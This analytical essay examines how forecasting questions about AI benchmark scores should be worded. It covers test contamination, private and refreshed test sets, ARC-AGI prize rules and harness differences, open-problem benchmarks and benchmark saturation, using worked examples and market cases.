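Proof of contamination also tends to arrive too late to affect how a question resolves. Metaculus' question about when a model would reach 75% on SWE-bench Verified resolved as June 12, 2025, eight months before OpenAI published its evidence of memorised fixes. Wu and colleagues analysed the ten leading entries as of October 2025, and the best scored 78.8% on the whole test but 74.7% on the problems that remained after filtering. A moderator who required 75% on clean problems might have kept the question open for months longer, but would have been relying on an analysis that didn't exist yet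 and on a harder mix of problems.

Traders on Manifold's market for the best Humanity's Last Exam score of 2025 debated whether a score inflated by overfitting should count. The exam's organisers had published most of the questions and kept others private to detect overfitting, which means doing well only on familiar items. One trader asked about a model that scored above 90% on the public questions but noticeably worse on the private ones, and thought the 90% should count if the market's chosen source listed it, because a weak check for overfitting was "kinda priced in".

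Others trusted the leaderboard's maintainers to catch cheating. But one trader pointed out that the maintainers might leave the score up with a disapproving footnote. The market would then still need a rule for whether the score counted. Someone joked that a related market gave people an incentive to train a model on the exam.

The argument that forecasters can allow for contamination in their predictions works well for ordinary leakage. A forecaster who expects a model to have memorised 10% of the items and to get 75% of the rest right should predict a score of 77.5%, and it would be unfair to mark that forecast wrong because the moderator later threw out the leaked items. The argument works less well for deliberate cheating, where one specially trained model could raise the record by 40 points. Forecasters can give that a small probability, but the question's resolution then depends partly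 on whether somebody cheats.

Unless the rules say otherwise, a contaminated score should therefore count. A writer who wants to exclude such scores, and can't use a private test, needs to say what evidence is enough and when it must appear:

> A score does not count if, within 30 days after the deadline, the model's developer acknowledges training on test items or the resolution source withdraws the score. A warning or footnote alone does not disqualify the score.

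The rules should also cover scores that developers have filtered. *SWE Atlas* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several SWE-bench editions for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers. A filtered score may measure the model better, but it doesn't cover all 500 problems, and another developer's filter could leave a different set.

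## Private and continually refreshed tests as resolution sources

A question writer can avoid most arguments about leaked answers by choosing a test whose answers are hard to leak. Some test makers keep their questions private, some replace them every few months, and others use problems that nobody has solved. The drawback is usually that forecasters can no longer check a score or compare it with an older one.

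### Questions that outsiders can't see

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam can look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on the exam's public and private questions. The smallest leak they could detect depends on the size of the private set. If the private set had 500 questions and a model scored about 50% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points. The organisers would notice if a developer had trained on the whole exam, but they would miss a leak that raised the public score by two or three points, which is enough to change how a close threshold question resolves. Unless a question's rules name the private score, the private set affects the resolution only if the organisers withdraw a public score because of it.

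FrontierMath relies on privacy much more heavily, because Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private problems alone. Outsiders could read only 12 of the original 350 problems (ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4), so they could not have found most of the errors that Epoch AI's review found in 2026. If the problems had been public, mathematicians would probably have reported many of those errors sooner, and forecasters would have known how low the score ceiling was.

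A private test also becomes less private each time somebody uses it on a closed model. The model runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send the questions there. The tester keeps the answer key, but the developer could save the questions, pay specialists to solve them and train on the results. With FrontierMath, OpenAI already had most of the solutions under its contract with Epoch AI. ARC Prize keeps a separate semi-private set for testing closed models. Open-weight models don't have this problem because testers can run them on their own machines. A forecaster who uses a private test therefore has to trust both the keeper's answer key and the promises of every company whose closed model the keeper has tested.

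### Questions with a release date

There is decent evidence that models do worse on problems they can't have seen. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Roberts and colleagues on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. Language models' results there fell steeply on problems released after their training cutoffs. On earlier problems, models did better when the problem appeared more often on GitHub. Newer problems being more difficult could explain the drop, but would not as easily explain the link with GitHub.

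Models scored lower on both the hand-written counterpart to GSM8K and METR's private tasks, but slightly better on the questions that Zhang, Dev and colleagues generated from papers published after the cutoff. FrontierMath adds little evidence, because a score on ten public problems has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

LiveBench is designed to test models on questions that weren't in their training data. Some of its 18 original tasks draw on recent material, such as competition problems, news articles and film plots, while others are harder or more varied versions of tasks from older benchmarks. In one task, the organisers add spelling mistakes to the summaries of new research papers and ask the model to correct them. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test should be replaced in roughly six months. The organisers withhold new questions for a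 month and then publish them so that outsiders can audit the scores.

For a threshold question, the trouble is how the organisers choose what to replace. They retire the oldest and easiest tasks first, and they loosely aim for a success rate of 30% to 70% among the top models on each task. Suppose a model gets 95% of the retired questions right and 50% of their replacements. Its overall score falls by

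(95 − 50) / 6 = 7.5 points

even though the model hasn't changed. Someone who forecasts that a model will reach 80% on LiveBench in two years is betting partly on AI progress and partly on the organisers failing to make the test hard enough.

The test's contents also change. *Position* (2026) counts 21 datasets in seven categories, up from six categories at the start. LLM Stats' *LiveBench* puts OpenAI's o3-mini first at 84.6%, while the best score White and colleagues recorded in 2024 was 64.7%. Unless we know which release of the test produced each score, we can't tell how much of that difference reflects better models. Testers can specify the release in advance, as the UK AI Security Institute's version of *LiveBench* allows.

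LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, has a similar weakness. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* explains that the problems carry release dates, so a tester can select those released after a model's training cutoff. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score for a model released in March 2026 on 454 problems dated August 2024 to May 2025, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* lists 1,055 problems in all. If the 454 are among the 1,055, a model that solves 60% of the 454 and 95% of the rest would score 80% on the full collection. "80% on LiveCodeBench" could therefore mean that a model solves 60% of the 454 or 80% of them.

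A date window also becomes outdated. By March 2026, the newest of the 454 problems was about ten months old, so developers had had plenty of time to collect it and its solutions.

ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasting, asks for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so there are no answers to leak. According to Epoch AI, its scores are also adjusted for difficulty, which makes different rounds of questions easier to compare. But nobody can calculate the score until the events are over, so a resolution deadline has to allow for the wait.

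### Five problems out of fifteen

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects contest problems from Codeforces and international olympiads as soon as they appear, before anyone has posted a solution or discussed them online. It excludes LeetCode, one of LiveCodeBench's sources, because LeetCode problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. The Hard tier contains problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 3,000, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve. In June 2025, every model in the paper scored 0% on this tier.

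In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on this tier. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

That set had only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment under the post. The percentages look rather different as counts:

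| | Percentage | Problems out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the top four models at the time of the survey | 6.7% | 1 |
| Median expert, 2026 | 14% | about 2 |
| Median expert, end of 2030 | 33% | 5 |
| Top quarter of superforecasters, 2030 | at least 60% | at least 9 |
| GPT-5.2, soon after the survey | 33% | 5 |

The usual formula for a confidence interval works poorly with only 15 problems. If we treat them as a sample from a larger set of similar problems, the exact binomial 95% interval for 5 out of 15 is 12% to 62%. The median forecast of 14% is just inside that interval. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty.

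The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The reader was less impressed, because the top four earlier models had together solved three different problems and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a bit unfair to GPT-5.2, since it compares one model with the combined successes of four. Still, a jump from one problem to five is weak evidence about how quickly ability is growing.

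The institute notes that the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets, because the highest score counts. Forecasters should have allowed for this rule. Suppose the best system of 2026 could solve 20% of such problems on average, and its developer tested it on four quarterly sets of 15. The system would have a 51% chance of scoring at least 33% on at least one of them. A forecaster who expected a true success rate of 20% should therefore have predicted a highest score of about 33%.

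Quarterly sets may also differ in difficulty. A Codeforces contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating, and the chances at other ratings follow roughly the same formula that Arena uses. A system rated 2,900 would solve about 24% of problems rated 3,100 but only 5% of those rated 3,400, even though both belong to the Hard tier, which has no upper limit.

A better question would use a single score for all four quarters of a year and report the problems' average difficulty rating. With 60 problems, the margin of error for a score of 33% shrinks to about 12 percentage points either way. The rules should also forbid web search, because contestants and organisers post solutions soon after a contest ends.

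### Problems nobody has solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models solved none.

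Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI measured Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. At the real prices, the third solution cost $405, so it didn't count. It would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%, so the answer to a question with a 4% threshold would have depended on which prices Epoch AI used.

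Luck seems to matter less here than on LiveCodeBench Pro. In repeated attempts, Astra solved the same two conjectures every time, always for less than $300, and never solved any other conjecture that cheaply. With larger budgets, it solved three others at least once, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The answer to "How many of these problems has AI solved?" could therefore be two if only the official test counts, five if all of Epoch AI's attempts count, or up to 17 if outside solutions count too. The 17 include any problems that people solved without AI.

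Published solutions can enter the training data of later models. To address this, Epoch AI removes every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compares models on the rest. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the test harder over time. A future model that could solve those 17 problems and three more would score 29% on the original 68 problems and 6% on the 51 left after filtering. A forecaster predicting whether models will reach a long-range threshold needs to know which list will be used to resolve the question.

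### When checking becomes the weak point

A model can't have already seen the answer to an unsolved problem, as it may have on an ordinary test. But unsolved problems are harder to grade. There is no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether a new argument is correct, and an error in that decision can change a score just as a leaked answer can.

Lean removes much of this risk. Epoch AI uses a program called Comparator, which runs each submission in isolation and accepts it only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from permitted assumptions. A model therefore can't pass by changing a definition or assuming the result. But a computer still can't tell whether the Lean statement means what Erdős meant. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August with Lean proofs, none of which had been peer reviewed.

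Erdős problem 741 shows how this can go wrong, because it uses the word "density", which has several precise meanings in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that an AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved, but a moderator who insisted on the third reading would count it as unsolved.

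Formal checking can also make a score too low. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because the Lean library lacks a standard theorem the proof needs. Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids proofs by asking for objects such as graphs or polynomials that a program can test. But in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two of these problems because the checking programs could miss correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which puts the highest possible score between 60% and 90%.

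First Proof uses human judges instead. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors had already solved them but not published the proofs. That protects against leaks and guarantees that every problem has a solution. In the second round, four AI systems made 39 submissions, and thirty experts reviewed them without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three experts reviewed each submission. They also judged its originality and presentation, and could ask for revisions.

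Seven of the ten First Proof problems received at least one passing grade, but different systems may have passed on different problems, and the referees didn't all have to agree. A forecasting question about First Proof should specify whether one passing grade is enough and whether a proof that needs minor revisions counts. It should also allow for months without a new score, since the organisers have to repeat the reviewing for every new system.

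A test made of open problems can still leak if one of them has a forgotten solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about.

### Choosing a test for the question horizon

A private test set is usually the best choice for a question that closes within a year. The problems stay the same, few new companies see them before the deadline, and the organisation that runs the test will probably still be running it. These advantages weaken over several years. FrontierMath scores rose from under 2% to about 90% in less than two years, so even without a leak, scores would have had little room to rise further during a longer question.

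Refreshed tests also work well for short-term questions if the rules specify a window of problems from after the competing models' training cutoffs. For longer-term questions, the problems are still new to the models, but a fixed percentage no longer represents the same level of ability once the problems change. Codeforces ratings help because they measure a problem's difficulty by how human contestants did on it. A question for 2029 could be whether a model will solve half of that year's problems rated between 3,000 and 3,200, provided there are at least 60.

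Unsolved problems are best suited to forecasting questions that take years to resolve. The 68 Erdős conjectures and their Lean statements are public, so a moderator in 2032 could check a proof even if Epoch AI had stopped updating its page. For these questions, the count of solved problems is also safer than the official score, since $300 will probably buy much more computing in 2032 than now. The count is less suitable for short-term questions because it can stay the same for months and then jump when one company publishes a batch of proofs. A question writer would also need a rule for proofs that people and AI systems produced together.

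## ARC-AGI and the ARC Prize: a threshold with cost and privacy rules

The ARC Prize is a yearly AI competition whose rules include a benchmark threshold. In its first two years, the organisers offered a Grand Prize of several hundred thousand dollars for a system that could solve 85% of a private set of visual puzzles. The system also had to run cheaply and without internet access, and the team had to publish it. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 87.5% on a similar set of puzzles but did not win the prize. People who had made forecasts about "85% on ARC" had been answering several different questions.

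### How an ARC-AGI task works

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It later became ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this made-up task, digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

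```
  Example 1            Example 2            Test

4 . .    . . .       . 7 .    . . .       . 3 .
. . . →  . . .       . . 2 →  . . .       . 6 . →  ?
. . 5    4 . 5       . . .    . 7 2       8 . .
```

In the examples, the coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns. The test grid has two coloured cells in its middle column, a case the examples don't cover. The 3 could land on top of the 6, or it could disappear. A solver who can't decide may submit both grids, because competitors get two answers per test grid and earn credit if either is right. A single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. Real tasks have larger grids and less obvious rules, but they don't need specialist knowledge either.

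Anyone can download the 400 tasks of the original public evaluation set, along with a separate training set. The organisers keep 100 private tasks for the competition, where entries run offline. Closed models can't run offline, so the organisers test them on another 100 tasks, the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that using a separate set prevents the fully private tasks from leaking.

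### The Grand Prize rules

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the competition in June 2024. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) gives the initial Grand Prize as $500,000, and it soon rose to $600,000. The 85% threshold matched the organisers' estimate of human performance. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) quotes them saying that humans "easily score 85%" while the best AI systems scored 34%.

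Entries ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Each had a single graphics processor for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, and no internet connection. Teams also had to publish their solutions. The best published solution of 2024 scored 53.5%. A team called MindsAI scored higher but chose not to share its work (ARC Prize, 2024), so it couldn't win.

For 2025 the organisers doubled the computing allowance to about $50 for the whole run. They also began requiring teams to publish their solutions before learning their official private scores, so nobody could see a winning score and then decide to keep the method secret. During the contest, ARC Prize would show only semi-private scores. It would run the private set once at the end, so teams could no longer tune their systems to the private tasks by submitting repeatedly.

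The cost limit reflects the organisers' view that efficiency is part of general intelligence. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, ARC Prize argued that it no longer made sense to compare two systems' answers without also comparing their efficiency.

A second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, had looser rules and no prizes. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024), it allowed internet access and any amount of computing within a $10,000 cost limit.

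### What o3 scored and why it won nothing

ARC Prize published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. It reports two runs on the semi-private set. In the cheaper run, o3 generated six samples per task, scored 75.7% and cost about $26 per task. In the other, it generated 1,024 samples per task, scored 87.5% and cost about $4,560 per task, or $456,000 in total. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

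The 87.5% run cleared the threshold by less than its standard error, which is about 3.3 points on 100 tasks. But a higher score would not have won the Grand Prize either, because the run met none of the other conditions:

- **Private set:** ARC Prize had tested o3 on the semi-private set and would not send the private tasks to OpenAI's servers.
- **No internet access:** o3 ran on those servers, so it couldn't compete on Kaggle's offline machines.
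- **Compute limit:** The run cost thousands of times more than Kaggle's allowance.
- **Open solution:** OpenAI had not published the model.

The year's competition had also closed on November 10.

The 87.5% run was ineligible for the public leaderboard only because it cost far more than the $10,000 limit. o3 took first place there with 75.7% instead.

Even that placing depended on the price of a model that was not yet on sale. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the original cost of the six-sample run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December to those of o3-pro, at $80 per million. It seems to have missed the public run in the December update, because that run is still listed at $66,772, ten times the original cost. At $80 per million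 tokens it would be $8,880.

If the March prices were ten times the original ones, the cost of the 75.7% run on the semi-private set rose from about $2,000 to $20,000, then fell to $2,680. The first-place score would have exceeded the cost limit for most of 2025, even though o3's answers and the computation used to produce them hadn't changed.

### Which questions counted o3

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved as December 20, 2024. The title refers to "an AI" and includes no cost or privacy condition, so the $456,000 run was enough. The four forecasters' median prediction was July 2026, about a year and a half after the resolution date.

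In October 2024 Metaculus opened an almost identical question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024). It was still open in November 2025, when the median prediction of its 19 forecasters was June 2026. The title doesn't account for the difference. The detailed rules may have required the private set or a cost limit, or the moderators may have read similar rules differently. Someone who copied their forecast from the first question to the second could therefore have been making a very different prediction.

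Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* had a cost limit of roughly $10,000, and its January 1, 2025 answer resolved No. On the public tasks, o3 had scored 91.5% in a run that cost $760,000 and 82.8% in the cheaper run. The cheaper run solved about 331 of 400 tasks, nine short of the threshold. The market's creator had warned that the rules were unclear for private models without a known price. If o3 had solved nine more tasks in that run, the resolution would have depended on which price list the creator used.

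The Grand Prize had its own markets, including Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, where traders gave a 49% chance in December 2024. Its rules required a score of 85% on the private set, even if the organisers later changed their own threshold. Three months later, the organisers replaced the tasks. The old private set no longer carried a prize, so a system could now meet the threshold in the rules without claiming the prize, and the title required a claim. Manifold apparently resolved this conflict by adding "(v1, 2024 dataset)" to the title. One trader thought that a switch to harder tasks would be unfair to people who had worked hard on the old ones.

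| Question | What had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, opened July 2024 | An AI scores at least 85% | December 20, 2024 |
| Metaculus, opened October 2024 | An AI system scores at least 85% | Still open in November 2025 |
| Manifold, public set | 85% for about $10,000 by January 1, 2025 | No |
| Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* | The organisers award the Grand Prize | No under its rules, since nobody claimed the prize |

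### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 competition

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as its predecessor but rules that were harder to discover. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, although the average person scored 60%. ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of compute. The released version of o3 scored about 3% at medium effort, and at high effort it failed to respond or timed out on most tasks. These results don't quite test the prediction, because the released version differed from the one previewed in December.

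*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in that year's competition. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, came first with 24.0% on the private set at $0.20 per task, using a small model with four billion parameters. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%. NVARC received $25,000, according to ARC Prize, and the $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed.

The best AI systems were already doing much better outside the competition. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a startup, reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2025 using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Poetiq spent just under $8 per task, about 40 times as much as NVARC. It also used a much stronger model and was tested on public tasks, so the 51-point gap between the two can't show how much the extra spending mattered.

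"The best ARC-AGI-2 score of 2025" could therefore mean 24% or 75%. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* avoided this ambiguity by using the score of the submission that won the competition's Top Score Prize. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked about the competition's live leaderboard on August 31. Its 124 forecasters had a median of 24, the same as NVARC's final score. This doesn't show that they were right, because the live leaderboard used the semi-private set and August 31 was two months before the contest ended.

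Scores kept rising in 2026. That spring, a trader on Manifold put the best unrestricted ARC-AGI-2 score at about 77%, achieved by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When ARC Prize launched a third version of the benchmark in March, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated.

### The Grand Prize without the 85%

In 2026 the organisers changed the Grand Prize to reward the best written account of a solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers $275,000 for the winning account, which judges choose using six criteria. The first eligible system to score 85% on the private set earns a separate $150,000 Bonus Prize. In what looks like an earlier draft, ARC Prize planned to give the Grand Prize to the top score, however low.

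This makes Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* hard to resolve. Its main rule requires a winning submission to score at least 85%, but if the organisers change the test or the threshold, a fallback clause ties the market to whatever they call the "ARC Grand Prize". If they paid the $275,000 for a good write-up of a system that scores 40%, the market would resolve No under the main rule but seemingly Yes under the fallback clause. A system could also score 85% and win only the Bonus Prize, which the fallback clause wouldn't cover.

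In June 2026 the market stood at 45%. One automated trader had estimated 12%, mostly because the best score within the competition's limits was 24%. That estimate makes sense under the main rule but is nearly irrelevant if the market resolves under the fallback clause. We can't tell from the market price how many traders were forecasting AI progress and how many had noticed the new prize rules.

ARC Prize scheduled the final results for December 4, 2026. It had already announced the winners of a first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer. ARC Prize (2026) lists Tufa Labs first, with a system that plays by writing and running Python code. All three winners used open models of around 30 billion parameters. The announcement doesn't include their scores.

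### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

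By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI blamed the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which showed Sol doing much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The Decoder reports OpenAI's new score as 38.3%, above Opus 5. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. The comparison with Opus 5 is therefore doubtful too.

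When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A game can take hundreds of turns, and the harnesses differ in what the model keeps between them. With the Standard harness, Astra has to write down whatever it wants to remember, and only those notes carry over. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. OpenAI designed both features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

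| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

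At every effort setting, a question about reaching 85% would resolve Yes with the Provider Adapter and No with the Standard harness. A cost limit kept out o3's higher score in 2024, when the run above 85% cost 170 times as much as the run below it. It wouldn't keep out Astra's higher score, because the 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. With the Provider Adapter, the score also reflects the memory features each company has built. News sites widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and Astra's score is still about eight times as high as Sol's.

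There is also a good argument for the higher score, since people who use Astra can turn on the same features. Chollet told The Decoder's readers in July that general settings are fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for this benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies but accepted it as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Provider Adapter score seems better for a question about whether any AI can play these games, while the Standard score is safer for a question about which company's model is best.

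ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated in September that it was not calling Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of real life. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". That statement is based on Astra's results with the Provider Adapter, where it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

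### What the cost and privacy rules achieved

The privacy rules made the competition scores unusually trustworthy, because entrants never saw the private tasks and no company's servers received them. The semi-private set has weaker protection, because testing a closed model means sending the tasks to the company's servers. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says sponsors get no privileged access to either set.

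This protection also kept the strongest models out of the competition. The prize therefore measured what small open models could do on cheap hardware, which in 2025 was far behind what the best AI could do. The 24% would have badly misled forecasters who used it as a guide to AI's general reasoning ability.

Kaggle limits hardware and time, so a change in a company's prices can't affect who wins. The $10,000 limit on the public leaderboard depended on a price that ARC Prize had to estimate, and ARC Prize revised its estimate twice. A question with a limit in dollars should therefore specify which date's prices apply and what happens if the model has no public price.

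The publication rule gave researchers working methods to build on. It also made the prize depend on whether a team wanted to share its work, as MindsAI showed. A forecast about the prize has to allow for such decisions and for those of the organisers, whose 2026 rules let them issue more or fewer awards at their sole discretion.

Within two years, ARC Prize has changed the tasks, the computing allowance, the size of the Grand Prize and finally the achievement it rewards. These changes make the award an unstable basis for a forecasting question, even though the payment is public. A question about cheap, open AI would last longer if it specified a score of 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 private set within a hardware limit, without mentioning the prize.

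## Saturation and questions with the wrong time horizon

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%, in September 2026. Many forecasting questions stay open for longer than the fourteen months between those scores. A question asked in July 2025 about the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2028 would have been nearly settled more than two years early.

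### Ceiling, saturation and stagnation

A test's score ceiling changes only when somebody changes the test, but saturation also depends on the models. If faulty items put the ceiling at 84%, the test isn't saturated while the best models score 40%, but it is once several score between 81% and 83%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the test's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the test has stagnated. For example, the models may all score around 40% because they lack the same ability, and a new kind of model could pull ahead.

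To measure this, they compare the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the noise one would expect on a test of n items:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, which would make nearly any gap look meaningful on tests with hundreds of thousands of items. S uses √n instead, which weakens the effect of test size but also changes the rating of ordinary tests. With 400 items and scores of 90% and 86%, S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Dividing by n would give 0.05, which counts as low.

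Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language benchmarks, and 29 of them reached 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the formula. When they switched from √n to n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although their ranking hardly changed. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all score about 41% would therefore get a high value, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

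### Whether tests wear out faster than before

Claims about how quickly benchmarks saturate often give the time models took to reach human level, which can come before saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed human level within 18 months. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart in which models went from 33% to the expert level of 70% on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. The record on GPQA, a test of this kind, had reached 87.7% by the start of 2025, so scores had plenty of room to rise above expert level.

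Saturation can also be defined as passing a fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses 80%, and finds that at least one family of models had passed it on 27 of 52 benchmarks. The other 25 were mostly newer, as one would expect even if every benchmark took equally long to saturate.

Akhtar and colleagues come closer to testing whether benchmarks now saturate faster. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. If every benchmark took the same number of years to saturate, the share should rise steeply with age, so this small and statistically insignificant difference could mean that newer benchmarks saturate sooner. But most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports to be included, so the sample probably omits old benchmarks that developers dropped once they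 were saturated. That omission would also shrink the difference.

Individual tests do suggest a faster pace. The record on MATH took about 40 months to go from 6.9% to 94.8%, while the record on Tier 4 covered a wider range in 14 months. These two tests can't establish an average, because both are famous and the corrections to Tier 4 in June 2026 raised its scores.

The same study found no sign that private tests last longer, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. More items mean less expected noise, so the same gap counts for more.

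An older study shows why extrapolation can fail even before saturation. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 series of record scores, from 654 language and computer vision benchmarks, by the shape of their curves. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat before a sudden jump. Scores may be flat because the test has reached its ceiling, the technology has stalled or researchers have lost interest, and forecasters often can't tell which until the jump comes. Only half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the full collection had results from three or more dates, so many had too few results to extrapolate from.

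### A worked forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4

Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster knows two record scores on Tier 4, 5% from July 2025 and 48% from the current month, and wants to predict September. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. In its simplest form,

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = a + bt

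where s is the score and t the time in months. The left side is −2.94 for a score of 5% and −0.08 for 48%. It rose by 2.86 in ten months, so b is 0.286 per month. Four more months bring it to 1.07, which corresponds to a score of 74%. Astra's score was 24 points higher.

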